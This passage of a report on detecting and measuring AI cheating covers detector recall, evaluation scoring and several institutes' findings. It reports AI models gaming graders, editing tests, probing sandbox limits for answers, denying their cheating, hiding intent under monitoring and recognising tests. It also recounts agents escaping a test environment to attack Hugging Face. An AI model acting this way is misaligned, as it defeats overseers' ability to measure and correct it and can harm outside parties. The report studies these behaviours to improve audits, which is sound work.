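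A drop in recall can loosen the bound considerably. If recall fell from 63% to 10%, the same clean sample would rule out only hacking rates above about 10%. If the policy found an exploit that the detector always judges legitimate, as Gemini did with the extra orders, the sample would give no upper bound on that exploit. Auditors should therefore measure recall again during training, using hacks from recent checkpoints and planted exploits of a kind new to the detector. Even then, the measured recall applies only to exploits similar to those tested.

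### What an audit report should state

Kezendirane is a good model for reporting, though the experiments are small. Before collecting the data for each of five studies, the author wrote down the detector, the threshold and the criterion for success. The paper gives both kinds of error, intervals for the main results, and the outcomes that missed the criterion. Two ideas that had looked promising in pilot tests failed under these rules.

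The report should state the stopping rule because it can change what a clean sample means. If a detector would flag 1% of all attempts, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no flags. An auditor who draws five such samples and reports only the best one has about a 22% chance of reporting no flags.

The table shows what a report might contain for the review of 300 trajectories, with invented numbers.

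| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Model and version, full instructions, and the score at which it flags an attempt |
| Evidence | Commands, outputs, submitted files and grader code, but no reasoning |
| Number of runs | One reading per trajectory |
| Sample | 300 attempts drawn at random from the 10,000 rewarded between updates 400 and 500 |
| Findings | 15 flags, none of which two engineers confirmed as a hack |
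| Recall | 38 of 60 planted hacks (63%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 74%), also listed by type of exploit |
| False alarms | 20 of 400 honest attempts (5%), with honest failures listed separately |
| Stopping rule | Sample size fixed before the review, with no samples discarded |

If the engineers would have recognised every real hack among the flags, these entries support an upper bound of about 1.6% on the rate of hacks like the planted ones, or about 2% if recall is at the low end of its interval. A report on an attack on the grader should also state the attack's stopping rule, the attacker's details and the honest pass rate.

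## Checking evaluation scores for cheating

An outside evaluator usually gets a finished model and no access to the rewards that trained it. The evaluator can still check whether the model earned its score by reading the transcripts (evaluators' usual word for trajectories), rerunning the tasks with any leak closed, and testing the passing answers more thoroughly. The evaluator can then report the score under each way of treating the cheating, since this choice can affect the score more than anything about the model does.

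### One set of attempts, three time horizons

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same attempts.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
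| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves 6 honestly, fails 6 honestly and passes 8 by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 6/20, or 30%, so the time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 14/20, or 70%, and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the 8 cheating attempts, the rate is 6/12, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

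Counting cheating as failure means assuming the model would have failed every time if it couldn't cheat, and counting it as success means assuming it would have passed every time. Discarding the cheating attempts means assuming it would have done as well as in its honest attempts, which is doubtful because models tend to cheat on the tasks they find hardest. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

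METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and any cheating METR missed would make even the lowest estimate too high. METR still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

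### What two government institutes found in their transcripts

Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that makes the result invalid. The model's intent doesn't matter for this purpose, according to CAISI's *Background*. The definition covers solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without fulfilling the task's purpose.

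CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that CAISI built because it had too many old transcripts for people to read. Three language models review each transcript. They receive a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and identifies the relevant messages, and the tool flags the transcript if the average rating is at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

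| Benchmark | How models cheated | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Disrupted a server without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

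These rates are lower bounds from 2025 and earlier models. They are also averages, which can hide a problem with a single model. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks, and o4-mini produced all five cases of fitting code to the tests. Its rate was therefore 1%, enough to change its rank against a model with a similar score. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that the tasks were flawed.

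Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing on Cybench. All of them tried to guess the secret answer to at least one puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't change their scores.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language model reviewed runs in which other models had to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system. Cheating meant leaving the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

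GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated. In 2025, METR reported that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked. But when AISI asked models about their own runs, they didn't consistently admit what they had done. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and often said the rules allowed them. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the cheating action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action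 in 40%.

AISI also reads the transcripts behind all its published capability results by hand, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none contain successful cheating. This review can also find faults that make a score too low, such as the refusals and broken tools reported in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. In one AISI test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

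### Closing the leak and running the tasks again

A transcript can show that a model copied the answer, but not whether it could have solved the task without copying. Rerunning the task with the leak closed tests this. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, their model still passed about two-thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which it had copied a published fix, so it would have been wrong to count all of those tasks as failures or all of them as successes. The two-thirds figure may be too high, because some agents found another way to copy when one was blocked.

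Blocking internet access to prevent cheating can also remove legitimate help. CAISI's background page cites a test in which models did about 15% worse after Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI had also seen models use the internet legitimately to read documentation during cybersecurity tasks. Under the policy in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding evaluations therefore run fully offline, while cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

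The benchmark's own documentation may not settle such choices. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. Its instructions for CVE-Bench also forbade models from looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, even though CAISI considered downloading the source code reasonable. The new rules allow the download, forbid looking up detailed analyses, and warn that reaching the required result without using the specified vulnerability counts as failure. Better rules also reduced the review tool's false alarms.

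Models may look for a task's answer even when the environment has been set up to keep it from them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, with three runs per task. Gui had blocked the network and removed all later versions of the code. Nearly every model still searched for the published fix, and on all but two of the tasks, at least one did. The models started with the project's history, then searched its internal storage, and in the most serious cases searched the whole file system or probed the limits of the sandbox. One model recognised that the task looked like a benchmark and guessed that the fix might still be in the stored files.

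Some of these searches may have been innocent. The agents could read files but not change anything, so looking around was much of what they could do, and the instructions Gui describes don't forbid looking for a fix. Claude Opus 4.8 met the criteria on only one task, where Gui accepts that inspecting installed packages was part of the job. Gui believes that models learned the habit from training environments that leaked answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training. The experiment also left out OpenAI's GPT models and didn't rank the models it tested.

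### Testing the answers that passed

Even a run without a leak or any sign of tampering can pass because the tests are weak. BenchJack attacks a benchmark to find such weaknesses, whereas Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, recheck answers that have already passed. The aim is to find a "witness test", which checks something the task asked for, passes on the reference solution and fails on the model's answer. The search has five steps:

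1. An agent makes three copies of the project: one with the model's changes, one with the reference solution and one with neither. Any official test that passes on the unchanged copy reveals nothing about the fix.
2. It divides the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
3. It examines the model's changes for code that no test runs, special treatment of tested inputs, and ordinary bugs.
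4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must pass on the reference solution and fail on the model's answer.
5. A second agent rejects any test that demands something the task description doesn't require. It judges this without using the reference solution.

TestJack refutes an answer if at least one test survives. It starts from the task description, which avoids a common problem with comparing programs directly, that an answer that differs from the reference solution may not be wrong. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier method that looked for any such difference, and reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing answers as wrong. If the description is too vague to show whether a behaviour is required, TestJack can report a fault in the description and let the answer's pass stand.

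Yao and colleagues applied this to five coding benchmarks, three of which had been built to avoid weak tests. Of 8,862 attempts, 4,487 had passed. TestJack refuted 1,545 of these, or 34.4%, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

The 34.4% includes honest oversights, so it isn't a rate of reward hacking. In one refuted answer, the model cut a compressed file short to pass a test of its length, which left the file unusable. In another, the code failed when a list was assigned to itself in reverse order, a case the model had probably overlooked. Both answers should lose credit, but only the first is evidence of cheating.

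The 33.2% isn't a fully corrected score either. TestJack rechecks only passing answers, so it can only lower a score, but OpenAI found that two of the same benchmarks also have tests that reject correct solutions. The number of refuted answers also depends on how strictly a language model interprets the task description, and Rajan's two reviewing models gave different verdicts on some of the same fixes. If one in ten of TestJack's refutations were mistaken, the success rate would still be only about 35%, so a moderate error rate wouldn't change the main finding.

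A cheaper version first writes extra tests for each task and fully examines a random sample of answers. It then runs every confirmed test on the other answers to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the refuted answers at 15.4% of the cost. Reusing tests works because models often make the same mistake on the same task.

### Reporting more than one score

An evaluator who has done these checks can report several scores side by side. In an invented example, a model attempts 200 tasks and passes 120. Reviewers confirm that 20 of the passes involved cheating. When the model repeats those 20 tasks with the leak closed, it passes 12 honestly. Further tests then refute 15 of the resulting 112 passes.

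| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As originally graded | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Cheating counted as failure | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| Cheating discarded | 100 / 180 | 55.6% |
| After repeating the 20 tasks | 112 / 200 | 56% |
| After repeating them and testing further | 97 / 200 | 48.5% |

The last score is the best estimate of how often the model completed tasks without cheating. The evaluator shouldn't compare it with another model's original score, because the difference might come entirely from the extra checking. The evaluator should also rerun some tasks where nobody found cheating, to see whether closing the leak made the tasks harder to complete honestly.

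CAISI recommends publishing the transcripts as well, or a representative sample if the rest must stay private. After users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, outsiders were able to assess from the public transcripts how much this had affected the rankings.

### How often models cheat when they can

A propensity test measures how often a model cheats when it has the opportunity. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks that models can solve honestly but that also offer shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers left in the workspace. Software logs every command and file access, and scores the result and the use of shortcuts separately. In one task, o3 found the answer file and copied from it instead of searching a service log, so the software scored the result as correct and also recorded an exploit.

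Exploit rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. The two share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this is strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploits, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

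The low rates are uncertain because Thaman gave each model only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks. If each counts as one observation, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but nearly 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one, which is large compared with most of the rates the benchmark is meant to measure. Securing the environment, for instance by removing the answer files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks.

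In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives rates across 25 scenarios from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The company's announcement (Gray Swan, 2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the best models and lists a slightly different set of OpenAI models, so the two accounts may be based on different versions of the results.

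With 25 scenarios, a rate near 4% could mean that a model occasionally cheats in all of them, or that it always cheats in one and never in the others. In the second case, replacing a single scenario could move the score by four points. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, but the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to come from one or two unusual scenarios.

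Gray Swan has commercial interests in this field. It runs private evaluations for AI labs, and it called itself the security company that every major frontier lab trusts when it announced a $40 million funding round. It also developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells its own AI models. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The reward-hacking test isn't one of those 12 benchmarks, and Nvidia's models were among the worst on it, so the results don't obviously favour Nvidia. Outsiders can also examine the published data.

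The percentages in this section measure different things, so they can't form a single ranking.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Runs that succeeded by cheating | 0.1% to 4.8%, by benchmark and method |
| AISI | Cybersecurity runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1%, by model |
| Thaman | Runs that used an exploit, whatever the result | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
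| Gray Swan | Reward hacking across 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing answers that break a requirement | 34.4% overall |

### Models that recognise a test

A low rate on a propensity test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. The Romanian news site Financiarul, citing Fortune, reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reasoning identified the situation as an evaluation in about 41% to 51% of cases, depending on how much it reasoned. These rates cover only suspicions the model wrote down.

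METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

One response is to make tests look more like real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tries this with Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and observes how a target model behaves in it. Normally the auditor also has to invent the instructions, tools and code, which can look artificial. The researchers instead gave the auditor real ones to use or adapt.

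The effect was measured with a "realism win rate", which is how often a judge model picks an audit transcript over one from real use when asked which is real. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50%. In five scenarios, with ten audits each, the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to fix code to satisfy an impossible test without changing the tests. Real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target's cheating rate didn't change significantly.

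The experiment shows that real materials make an audit harder to recognise, at least for this judge, but it leaves open whether recognising a test affects cheating. The judge still identified the audit about two-thirds of the time, and the impossible test remained as a clue in every scenario. A model might also change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. With only 50 audits per condition and a cheating rate near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 20 percentage points.

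The win rate doesn't directly measure what the target suspected, because the judge had a real transcript for comparison while the target saw only its own situation. Kissane and colleagues repeated the audits with Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking. It cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the uncertainty was large.

Some situations look like tests even when the materials are real. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% with real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations about harmful subjects. For coding evaluations, ordinary tasks with a known loophole are therefore probably better than dramatic ones.

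### The Hugging Face incident and the cost of getting caught

The way an evaluation scores failure can also make cheating more attractive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Sources disagree about why. The Decoder writes that the models wanted a benchmark solution. Financiarul, again following Fortune, writes that they were trying to hide earlier cheating. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. METR's account deserves the most weight because it is based on the agents' own records.

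According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined how that evaluation assigned scores. An agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

A simple calculation shows the incentive. Suppose an honest attempt at a task is certain to fail and scores 0. Cheating scores 1 if nobody notices, and the chance of detection is 60%. If a detected cheat also scores 0, cheating earns an average of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is better than honesty. If detection instead costs a penalty P, cheating earns

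0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × P

This falls below 0 when P exceeds 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. In general, if the chance of detection is p and the gain is 1, the penalty P must exceed (1 − p) / p.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 2.33 |
| 10% | 9 |

The penalty can be smaller when honest attempts sometimes succeed. If an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 on average, and a penalty above (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.17 is enough. If the honest success rate is above 40%, cheating earns less on average than honest work even without a penalty. This fits Thaman and Gui's finding that models cheat more on harder tasks. False alarms raise the penalty needed. If honest attempts are certain to fail and the detector wrongly penalises 5% of them, the penalty has to exceed 0.4 / (0.6 − 0.05) = 0.73.

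The calculation applies most directly to training, where scores change the model. An evaluation normally doesn't update the model, so its scoring could have influenced the July agents only if earlier training had taught them to behave as if getting caught carried no extra penalty. Some evidence suggests that habits carry over this way. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, including a cybersecurity exercise in which it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

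A penalty can also reduce the chance of detection. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising models for reasoning about cheating didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, but taught them to hide their intent. If detection fell from 60% to 20%, the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from 0.67 to 4. OpenAI recommends against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. Reviewers can still use the reasoning if penalties are based on confirmed actions, although Wong and colleagues found that policies can also learn to evade monitors that check the submitted work.
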